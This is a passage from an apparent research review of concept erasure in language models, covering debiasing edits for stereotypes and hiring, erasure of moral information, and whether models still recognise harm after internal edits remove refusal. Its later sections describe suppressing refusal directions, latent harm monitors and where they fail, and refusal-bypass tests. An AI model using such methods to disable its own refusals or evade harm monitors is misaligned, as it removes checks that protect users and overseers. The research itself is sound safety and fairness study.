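*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared INLP with four other methods. One of its benchmarks, StereoSet, completes a sentence such as "our housekeeper is" in three ways, with a stereotype ("Mexican"), an alternative ("American") and an unrelated word ("computer"). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotype to the alternative, so 50 means no overall preference.

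| Concept erased with INLP | BERT, before | BERT, after | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.3 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| Race | 57.0 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Religion | 59.7 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

INLP modestly reduced the preference for gender stereotypes but did not help with race or religion. Erasing gender also raised GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 30.2 to 42.5. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50, so an edited model can appear less biased simply because it has become worse at predicting language.

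StereoSet's check on language ability may miss such damage. It measures how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to an unrelated one, and for GPT-2 this figure rose from 91.0% to 91.6% after INLP, even though perplexity was 40% higher. Liang and colleagues relied on the same measure when they reported that A-INLP lowered GPT-2's stereotype score for religion from 58.0 to 50.0 without harming its language. StereoSet also scores completions that people wrote in advance, so it can't show which stereotypes a model would introduce on its own.

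### Hiring decisions in newer models

Results on newer models are more encouraging, at least for yes-or-no decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants and instructed them not to discriminate. The résumés were the same except for the names, which suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate.

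These instructions worked with simple prompts, but when the prompt also described a real company and its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates grew from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

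The researchers then used the affine edit that Marshall and colleagues had proposed for refusal. At every layer and token, they set the activation's component along a race direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and did the same for gender. The difference in interview rates usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5% in the four open models they edited. The directions came from synthetic examples but also worked on real résumés, including ones where the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for two of the models, by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

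This edit is incomplete even as linear erasure. The researchers divided each coordinate of the difference between the group means by that coordinate's standard deviation, then projected along the result. This adjusted direction generally differs from the original one, so some of the difference between the means survives, and a new probe could probably detect it. Yet the edit removed almost all of the measured bias, whereas LEACE left most of the gap in two of the three biography models.

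The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain this. In the hiring experiment, the model's later layers were trained on unedited hidden states and weren't retrained after the edit. In *LEACE*, the gap shrank far more when the researchers kept the original classifier instead of retraining it. The hiring experiment also used the same résumés for both groups, so race and gender were unrelated to qualifications. In the biographies, gender is correlated with profession and with much of what people write about themselves.

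An edit can also target a signal that does not affect the model's answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes could partly detect the gender of the name at the end of a message, with a peak score of 0.717, but the name had no effect on the answers. Writing style associated with gender did affect the answers, and probes detected it with a score of 0.988. Erasing the name's gender would probably not change the answers, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that they did not depend on gender cues.

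### When indifference is the goal

A fair hiring model gives the same answer whichever name is on the résumé. An edit can achieve this by moving the model's representations of both groups to the same place. The choice of place matters little, provided the model still works normally there. Singh and colleagues moved the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's, and preliminary experiments suggested that the choice made little difference.

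A model that responds identically to toxic and benign prompts might be polite after both or abusive after both, so the choice of target is crucial when erasing toxicity. In the earlier log-odds example, LEACE moved both kinds of prompt to their average, which made a toxic word more likely after benign prompts. An equivalent edit for gender in hiring would lower the interview rate of the favoured group and raise that of the other, which is what fairness requires. For toxicity, however, responding identically may be a failure, because the model is supposed to treat insults and polite remarks differently.

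Even with gender, a model should be indifferent only in some of its outputs. For example, it should still assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he" after "The woman said that". Karvonen and Marks therefore aimed to stop race and gender from influencing a model's decisions, not to erase all its information about them. They note that an edited model might still associate nurses with a stereotype.

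A model may also need to recognise bias to avoid it. The most effective method in the survey by Meade and colleagues was Self-Debias, which doesn't use projection. It prompts the model to write discriminatory text, then makes the words favoured by that prompt less likely in the model's output. Self-Debias reduced stereotype scores for gender, race and religion in both BERT and GPT-2, and raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 30.2 to 31.9. It relies on the model's knowledge of what sexist text looks like and doesn't require removing its knowledge of gender. Erasing gender might leave the model's ability to recognise sexist text largely intact, but erasing the concept of sexism would threaten that ability directly. Erasing toxicity is more like erasing the concept of sexism than erasing gender.

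## What happens to moral judgment when moral information is removed?

Erasing moral information from a model carries the same risk as erasing information about toxicity, because the model may need that information to behave well. It is also harder to say exactly what to erase. When a prompt describes someone mocking a crying child, a model may encode that this is a moral matter, that it is bad, and that the word "morally" has just appeared. Researchers have removed or altered each of these kinds of information, mostly with simpler edits than LEACE, and the effects differ greatly.

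### A moral direction in BERT

Language models' hidden states carried information about right and wrong well before chatbots became common. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues turned verbs such as "lie" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and encoded them as vectors with a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. The first principal component of these vectors roughly separated things people should do from things they shouldn't.

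Schramowski and colleagues extended this work in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1 along the moral direction and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score reflected more than the verb. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. There were odd exceptions, such as eating meat, which scored −0.6 although the students were evenly split about it and the online participants mostly approved. When the researchers used random verbs instead of ones they had selected for their moral associations, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best.

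They then used the direction to filter GPT-2's output. At each step, the filter took GPT-2's most likely next tokens and used BERT to score the text so far with each one added. The filter dropped tokens that took the score below a threshold, but always kept at least five. With the threshold at zero and ten continuations per prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.66 to 0.39 on toxic prompts and from 0.38 to 0.22 on non-toxic ones.

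GPT-2 did not change. The moral information was in BERT, and a separate program connected it to what GPT-2 wrote. We therefore can't learn from this experiment whether a language model uses its own moral information when it writes or judges. To find that out, researchers have to change that model's own information.

### Pairs of phrases that differ in one respect

The unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If editing part of a model changes the next word the model predicts, that part could be responding to any of these features. To separate them, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of short phrases. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other, and they differ by at most three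 tokens.

| What the pair involves | Better / worse version | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence (one's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
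| Reasoning and evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| No judgment of conduct | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed with them. The annotators rated how moral the difference within each pair was on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the moral pairs 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

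Each prompt opened with two sentences, about a sunny day being good and a flat tire being bad, which made the model more likely to continue with an evaluative word. Then came a phrase followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The researchers scored each prompt by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. The difference between the scores of a pair's two versions can range from −2 to 2. For moral pairs in prompts without "morally", the median difference was 0.71.

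Liga and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from 2024, drawn from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models received the prompts as plain text rather than as a chat.

### Removing the standard

All 14 models could usually tell which standard a pair involved. The researchers gave them five example sentences, then prompts to complete, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Among words for the five standards, the one each model rated most likely matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, the range was 54% to 76%.

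To find out whether this information affects verdicts, Liga and colleagues looked for a direction that carries it. They did this in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using a tool called a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state partway through a model would change the final hidden state, and therefore the next word. Let J be the matrix of these effects, averaged over ordinary text, and let u be the vector with which the model scores a word at the output. The word's score then rises fastest when the hidden state moves along Jᵀu. Up to scaling, the direction they used was

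direction = Jᵀ (u for moral words − u for words about the other standards)

The lens showed that the models contained moral information even when the prompt ended in a plain "is". At the best layer, the estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99.

They then edited the hidden state at the prompt's last token, after a single layer, either projecting the direction out or replacing it with the direction of words about safety. In seven of the eight models, these edits weakened the verdicts on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and weakened those on other pairs less or not at all. As a control, they made similar edits with directions built from random words. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model, probably because the word itself supplied the standard.

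Even a 10% reduction would lower a verdict of 0.71 only to 0.64, so the model would still clearly favour comforting the child over mocking it. This might seem to suggest that models hardly need to represent something as a moral matter in order to judge it.

However, the edit probably left much of the information in place. It changed the hidden state at only one token, so the standard could still reach later layers from the earlier tokens. It also didn't guarantee that a linear probe would fail, because Liga and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on particular words, not to match the difference between the class means. The information is also widespread, since a linear classifier identified the standard with 83% accuracy using only what ten randomly chosen attention heads had added to the hidden state. Applying LEACE at every layer might well have a larger effect.

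The edit also targeted only information about which standard applies to an act, not whether the act is good or bad. A model could lose the information that mocking a child is a moral matter and still treat it as bad, just as a person can disapprove of something without deciding whether it is immoral or merely rude.

### Removing heads that every judgment uses

Removing parts of the model that produce verdicts had a much larger effect. To find these parts, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the worse version of a pair, but replaced one attention head's output with its output on the better version. A larger change in the model's score meant that the head mattered more. They tested every head this way on 73 moral pairs from an earlier set, then picked the ten in each model whose effect was most clearly larger on moral pairs than on neutral ones.

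If these heads were specific to morality, they should matter less when the model judges manners or prudence. The researchers tested this on the new pairs by dividing each head's effect by the total effect of all heads. When the prompt contained "morally", the ten heads' combined share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs.

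The heads seem to matter even when no one's conduct is being judged. They initially appeared to matter about a fifth more for pairs about norms than for descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests. The researchers therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads mattered as much for these pairs as for judgments of conduct.

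Liga and colleagues then removed the ten heads by replacing each head's output with its average. This weakened verdicts on moral pairs by a median of 23% with "morally" in the prompt and 18% without it. Verdicts on other norms weakened by 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads from the same layers typically weakened verdicts by only 2% to 3%.

They also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Half describe acceptable acts, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for the two groups by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. These figures are medians across the 14 models, and the ranges cover three kinds of prompt. In 10 to 13 of the models, depending on the prompt, removing the ten heads reduced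 the difference more than removing any of the 20 random sets did.

This is good evidence that moral verdicts depend on particular parts of a model, and that those parts also produce other kinds of verdict. But more than 60% of the difference remained, and a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. If every scenario's score moved towards the average by the same proportion, the model would still rank them in the same order.

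The heads also mattered less consistently when the models had to choose between acts. The researchers presented the two versions of a pair as options A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". Removing the heads weakened the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24%, but the effect was larger than that of removing any random set in only six of the 14 models. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference became stronger. So the heads may matter more for producing words such as "wrong" than for choosing well. Judging and acting may depend on different parts of a model in other cases too. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), an edit that suppressed refusal left moral judgment intact in OLMo and Qwen, though not in Llama.

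Liga and colleagues didn't have the models generate free-form text, so their results don't show whether any of these edits would make a model behave worse.

### Reversing the verdict

If every kind of judgment uses the same heads, hidden states might also contain a general direction from bad to good. Liga and colleagues looked for one by averaging, across pairs, the difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions. The directions from moral pairs and from pairs about other norms were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the direction from the other norms to the hidden state made all 14 models rate moral acts, as well as harvests and hedges, more favourably. The scores rose by 40% to 240% of the size of the verdict.

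This is steering, so it shows that the direction can change verdicts, but not that verdicts depend on it. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, came closer to erasing the verdict. To get a direction, they subtracted a model's average hidden state for 48 descriptions of harmful acts from its average for 48 descriptions of virtuous acts. Removing this direction with mean projection didn't reliably affect the models' moral ratings, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses a hidden state's component along the direction instead of setting it to zero. They suggest that removal may have failed because the models represent morality strongly or redundantly, in which case other directions would still encode the verdict.

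Their measure may be another reason. They correlated the models' ratings with human ratings, and a correlation doesn't change when all ratings shrink towards the middle by the same proportion. If removal had halved the difference between the ratings of donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine, the correlation could have stayed the same. The verdicts measured by Liga and colleagues would have shown such a change.

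Cho and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models confuse different kinds of "good". They wrote 68 sentences in which moral value and grammar varied independently, and many models rated the grammar of sentences about immoral acts lower. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects 9.29. Some models also estimated a lower price for a watch or a clock if someone did something harmful near it. Qwen2.5-7B's estimates correlated more strongly with the morality of the act (0.73) than with the object's actual price (0.24).

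Reversing the moral direction made the ratings of both grammar and price more accurate. This is surprising because, if reversal had truly swapped good and bad, sentences about harmful acts should have received better grammar ratings, which would be just as wrong. Perhaps the direction captured only about half of morality's influence on these ratings, so reversing it cancelled the other half.

Both studies suggest that a model's moral judgments overlap with its other evaluations, so erasing the difference between right and wrong acts might also change how the model rates manners, essays or prices. The change was an improvement in the cases Cho and colleagues tested, but removing the general direction from bad to good could make a model worse at judging anything.

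### Moral foundations and dilemmas

Some researchers divide morality into several concerns instead of treating it as a single scale. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account from psychology, lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. If models represent these concerns separately, an edit could remove one and leave the others.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they computed a direction from the average hidden states of short scenarios, then steered each model along that direction while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to steering strength. They chose which layer to steer in each model by how well the layer responded,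 so a random layer would probably do worse.

Fine-tuning changed how easily the models could be steered, but not in a consistent direction. Instruction-tuned Qwen models responded two to four times less than their base versions, while Llama-3.1-8B's response more than tripled. An edit tuned on a base model may therefore affect the chat model built from it quite differently.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a linear probe for each of six moral foundations in small OLMo models, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. The six directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic. Moral foundations therefore seem to share something, though it could be emotional charge rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson raised this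 possibility but didn't test it.

When Reblitz-Richardson projected out a moral foundation's direction, the model's predictions worsened more for text about that foundation than for text about the others. This is the most direct removal experiment on moral foundations covered here, but Reblitz-Richardson calls it preliminary. It had no random-erasure control, so removing any stable direction might have had a similar effect.

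Reblitz-Richardson also examined 300 moral dilemmas, each of which sets two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain, so care conflicts with authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible conflicts. About 11% of the squared length of the probes' directions lay in the space spanned by the six foundation directions.

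According to the abstract, this is a sign that the model "represents moral tension itself". But the dilemmas were short narratives, while the sentences used for the foundations were plain statements, and the paper elsewhere attributes much of the remainder to this difference in style. Probes trained on narratives with only one moral concern would help separate the two explanations.

Another result in the paper suggests that 90% is not surprising. Reblitz-Richardson also computed foundation directions in a larger OLMo model from an independent set of scenarios. Their cosine similarities with the original directions for the same foundations were between 0.07 and 0.21. The two directions for a foundation therefore shared at most 0.21², or about 4%, of their squared length, so more than 95% of the squared length of one care direction lay outside the other. The independent set had only five scenarios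 per foundation, so much of this could be noise, but small samples are common in such studies.

A small overlap can be enough to detect a concept. The original foundation directions ranked a dilemma above its matched neutral sentence more than 95% of the time. Erasing all six would remove this signal, but a new probe could probably detect the dilemmas using the 90% that doesn't overlap.

### Topic, verdict and cue word

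Before erasing "morality", a researcher has to choose two groups of texts to make indistinguishable. What gets erased depends heavily on this choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for texts about moral matters and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for right acts, −1 for wrong acts and 0 for neutral texts. The table shows what mean projection does with three pairs of groups.

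| Text | Before | Wrong acts vs neutral texts | All moral vs neutral texts | Right vs wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Wrong act | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Right act | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Erasing the difference between all moral texts and neutral ones removes information about whether a text concerns morality but preserves information about whether an act is right or wrong, assuming the moral texts describe equal numbers of right and wrong acts. Erasing the difference between right and wrong acts does the opposite. Erasing only the difference between wrong acts and neutral texts makes those two indistinguishable but leaves right acts unchanged. A probe for "immoral versus neutral" would then fail, but a probe for right versus wrong would still work perfectly.

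Liga and colleagues aimed their edit at the topic and Cho and colleagues aimed theirs at the verdict, but neither edit separated the two as cleanly as this example does. When Liga and colleagues added the average difference between moral pairs and pairs about other norms, the models became more likely to classify something as a moral matter, but they also rated every kind of pair less favourably. Moral topics seem to come with a negative tone, perhaps because people often write about morality when someone has done wrong.

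The topic can be absent from a text, but it is less clear what it would mean for the verdict to be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain models' predictions, applies LEACE only to concepts that can be absent, such as a medical symptom. It calls erasure "ill-defined" for concepts that switch between two "non-null states", such as gender. LEACE's formula works equally well in both cases, so the difficulty is in interpreting the result. Erasing the topic might make a moral text resemble a text about something else, whereas erasing the verdict puts theft and generosity both at the average of right and wrong. The model still judges them, because it has to choose a next word after "Stealing is", but it may now judge them alike.

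The cue word is the easiest of the three to erase by accident. Liga and colleagues examined features from sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers often label features by the texts that activate them. The team first looked for features that activated more strongly on moral pairs than on neutral ones. Because the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically", they then swapped the final words.

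In one Llama model, the average activation of 91 such features was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised their average to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007. The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", and they responded strongly even to the nonsensical "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". Removing them when the word was present changed the verdicts on both moral and non-moral pairs.

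Comparing prompts with the same ending avoids this mistake, but researchers can still confuse the topic with the moral standard. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened verdicts on moral pairs by 5% to 9% and hardly affected other pairs. To see what these neurons responded to, they wrote twin pairs in which the same carelessness endangers either someone else or oneself, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Endangering your child is a moral matter, while endangering yourself is mainly a matter of prudence.

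Removing the neurons weakened the verdicts on both twins by nearly the same amount, for example 5.9% and 5.4% in the smallest Llama model. So the neurons seem to respond mostly to the situation, such as a car journey without a seatbelt, and not to whether someone else is at risk. But the models did represent that distinction. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs but not on the twins gave the moral twin the higher moral score about 90% of the time.

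## Does a model that stops refusing still recognise harm?

Refusal is the clearest case of avoidance in chat models. A model may get a low toxicity score only because it is unable to write toxic text, but a model that declines to help with a burglary has plainly avoided something, and researchers can count such replies. A very small internal change can stop a chat model from refusing. The changed model might no longer recognise harmful requests, or it might recognise them and help anyway.

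### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A chat model's hidden states might contain a single signal for both whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Ordinary requests can't show whether this is so, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered.

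The researchers compared hidden states from two points in the processing of a prompt. At one point, the exceptions resembled other requests that were equally harmful, whatever the model went on to do. At the other, they resembled requests with the same outcome, so a harmful request that the model answered looked like a harmless one. The researchers derived a direction from each point, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction also varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did.

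Pushing hidden states along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues instead described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

| Request | No push | Push along the harmfulness direction | Push along the refusal direction |
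|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (pushed towards harmless) | No |

These are the typical answers. The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing that judgment.

The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is good. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal, so that direction can't be the same as the refusal direction.

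The second half is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a word that models use to refuse. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" as a refusal, and suggested that the refusal direction works shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. Pushing along that direction probably makes "No" more likely whatever the question is, since it changed the answer about the harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally would mean that the model now judged the request harmless. If so, the answers don't show whether the model's judgment changed. Answer words unrelated to refusing, such as "A" and "B", would make a fairer test.

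Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm signal changed little in models after further training made them accept harmful instructions. These models had lost much of their avoidance, but a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How much the harm signal contains

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the separation in 15 chat models with a test that doesn't depend on the word "No". They scored each request by how much closer its hidden states were to those of typical harmful requests than to those of typical harmless ones. They then took pairs of models and kept only the requests that one model refused and the other answered.

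On these requests, let π_A be the AUROC with which A's score picks out the requests that A refused, and let π_B be the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models' scores depend only on the text, and in the same way, they rank the requests identically. Because A refused exactly the requests that B answered, a ranking that places A's refusals high places B's low, so π_B = 1 − π_A and Π is zero. Π is positive if each model's score tracks that model's own refusals. For comparison, the probability that a reply opens with a typical word of refusal had a Π of 0.45.

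The median Π was 0.04 for the score from the harmfulness point and 0.23 for the score from the refusal point. The harmfulness score is therefore almost independent of whether the model refuses, as Zhao and colleagues had claimed.

However, the independent score turned out to be a poor detector of harm. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 requests whose wording pointed the wrong way, so that harmful ones sounded innocent and harmless ones sounded alarming. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each score's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused:

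| Method | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Score from the harmfulness point | 23% |
| Linear probe at the harmfulness point, 2,000 examples per class | 31% |
| Classifier based on word counts, same examples | 24% |
| Classifier based on a general-purpose text embedding, same examples | 33% |
| Score from the refusal point | 44% |

The linear probe did no better than a classifier that saw only the text, so most of the harm information the probe read was available from the wording of the request. One harmless request was for four synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but the score from the harmfulness point flagged it, apparently because of the word "murder".

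The hidden states did contain extra information in one case, when harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding reason. The linear probe ranked these requests better than the embedding classifier did in all 15 models, with an AUROC about 0.11 higher, but it needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class to do so.

The score from the refusal point caught the most harmful requests, but it mostly reflects the model's tendency to refuse. It can pick up cases where the model nearly refused, or refused in unusual words. The score would probably disappear along with the refusals, so it would be of little use for testing whether a model that stops refusing still recognises harm.

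These results conflict with an earlier claim by Zhao and colleagues. They turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard and found that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. With Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of one kind of disguised harmful request, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On the reworded requests, however, Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard with every model. The newer comparison deserves more weight because it covers more models and controls for false alarms.

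Both teams identified refusals by searching replies for set phrases, which misses many refusals. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests, all of which had been counted as answers, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that were worded differently. Zhao and colleagues' models may therefore also have refused some of the harmful requests they appeared to accept.

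This evidence doesn't show that the harm signal disappears when a model stops refusing. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer in which a harm direction survived the removal of refusal, although the direction varied with how the researcher combined the hidden states. The direction's survival may mean only that the model still encodes what the request says.

### Moral judgment without refusal

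Asking a model for its judgment is a stricter test than fitting a probe. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) reports results from both. When OLMo-3-7B lost refusal, its moral judgment stayed about the same (0.73 against 0.75), and a probe still identified moral content perfectly. This model's ability to judge an act wrong evidently doesn't depend on its ability to refuse.

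But OLMo refused only a quarter of the test requests before the edit and none afterwards, so it had little refusal to lose. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nine out of ten requests in another of the paper's tests, reacted differently. Removing refusal lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60. Random edits left accuracy at 0.747 ± 0.007, so general damage can't explain the drop. Stronger edits also produced larger drops.

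To explain the difference, Reblitz-Richardson studied what information the model uses when it refuses. The main experiment gave OLMo 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite judgments. Copying part of the model's internal state from one request to the other shifted its internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then limited the copying to a few moral directions and measured how much of the full shift remained.

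| Moral directions copied | Share of the shift in moral judgment | Share of the shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgment kept responding as more directions were included, but refusal stopped at about a quarter. A single harm direction, mostly outside the moral ones, accounted for 33% of the shift in refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to respond to a fairly narrow harm signal and to other information that has little to do with morality.

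In Llama, copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced only 59% of the shift in refusal. If Llama's refusals and judgments use much the same moral information, an edit that removes refusal could easily damage judgment too. Qwen2.5-7B fell somewhere in between, but 19 pairs were too few to tell where.

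This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper has a single author, and its main causal result comes from one model and 42 request pairs. The confidence interval for the contrast between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The experiment measured the model's internal signals, not its written output. Llama and OLMo differ in many other ways, any of which could explain why only Llama's judgment got worse.

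OLMo's training history gives another reason to think a model might still recognise harm after it stops refusing. Its developers released copies from many stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when each kind of information appeared. After 1,000 steps, the moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their form at the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the pretrained model. Refusal was thus largely added late, to a model that could already tell moral content from neutral text. Refusal may also have a narrower role than the attention heads that Liga and colleagues found behind both moral and non-moral verdicts.

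OLMo's result shows that moral judgment can survive without refusal. To call the two independent, researchers would also need to find a model that still refuses after losing its moral judgment.

### Training the two signals to work together

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, training might strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a model's hidden states often indicated harm while it was writing a harmful reply, even if they had not done so when it read the request.

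Their method trains a model so that its hidden states point along both the harmfulness and the refusal direction for harmful requests, and along neither for harmless ones. For a harmful request, the penalty during training is

penalty = max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)

where "harmfulness" and "refusal" are the cosine similarities between the hidden states and the two directions, and m is the target value. A similar penalty applies while the model writes its reply, and the model also practises refusing harmful requests in words.

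After this training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B complied less than a quarter as often in tests designed to bypass refusal. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of mistaken refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas ordinary refusal training on the same data raised it to 23.9%. Targeting the harm signal in training therefore seems to help a model refuse more selectively.

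However, the formula adds two separate penalties, so training can strengthen each signal without making refusal depend on harmfulness. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can only amplify a harm signal the model already has. The method helped least with requests whose hidden states barely differed from those of harmless requests.

### Erasing politics and counting refusals

The reverse experiment removes information from a model and counts how often it still refuses. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to test whether models refuse politically sensitive requests because the requests are harmful or because they are political. They erased the political information and tried to keep the information about harm.

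Yadav and colleagues fitted LEACE on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about non-political topics that are taboo in various cultures. They then ran the edited models on their collection of politically sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21% to 9%. They conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political context and OLMo much less so.

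Taken at face value, this would be one of the clearest demonstrations that erasing a concept changes avoidance. But the refusal rate leaves out an important group of replies. GPT-4o sorted the replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures, where a failure is irrelevant or nonsensical text. The rate is

refusal rate = complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + answers)

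This formula excludes failures. Suppose that after erasure, 80 out of 100 replies were nonsense, 3 were refusals and 17 were answers. The refusal rate would be 3/20, or 15%, even though the model had answered only 17 of the 100 requests. Before erasure, none of Llama's replies were failures. Yadav and colleagues don't report how many replies were failures after erasure for either Llama or OLMo.

Failures are a real possibility, because the same procedure broke another model, Llama Guard 3. It labels requests as safe or unsafe by generating text, and after erasure all of its outputs were failures. Yadav and colleagues describe this as the loss of its ability to safeguard, but a model that produces only failures has lost far more than its sensitivity to politics. PromptGuard, a classifier that doesn't generate text, flagged 95.9% of the prompts as malicious before erasure and 95.7% after.

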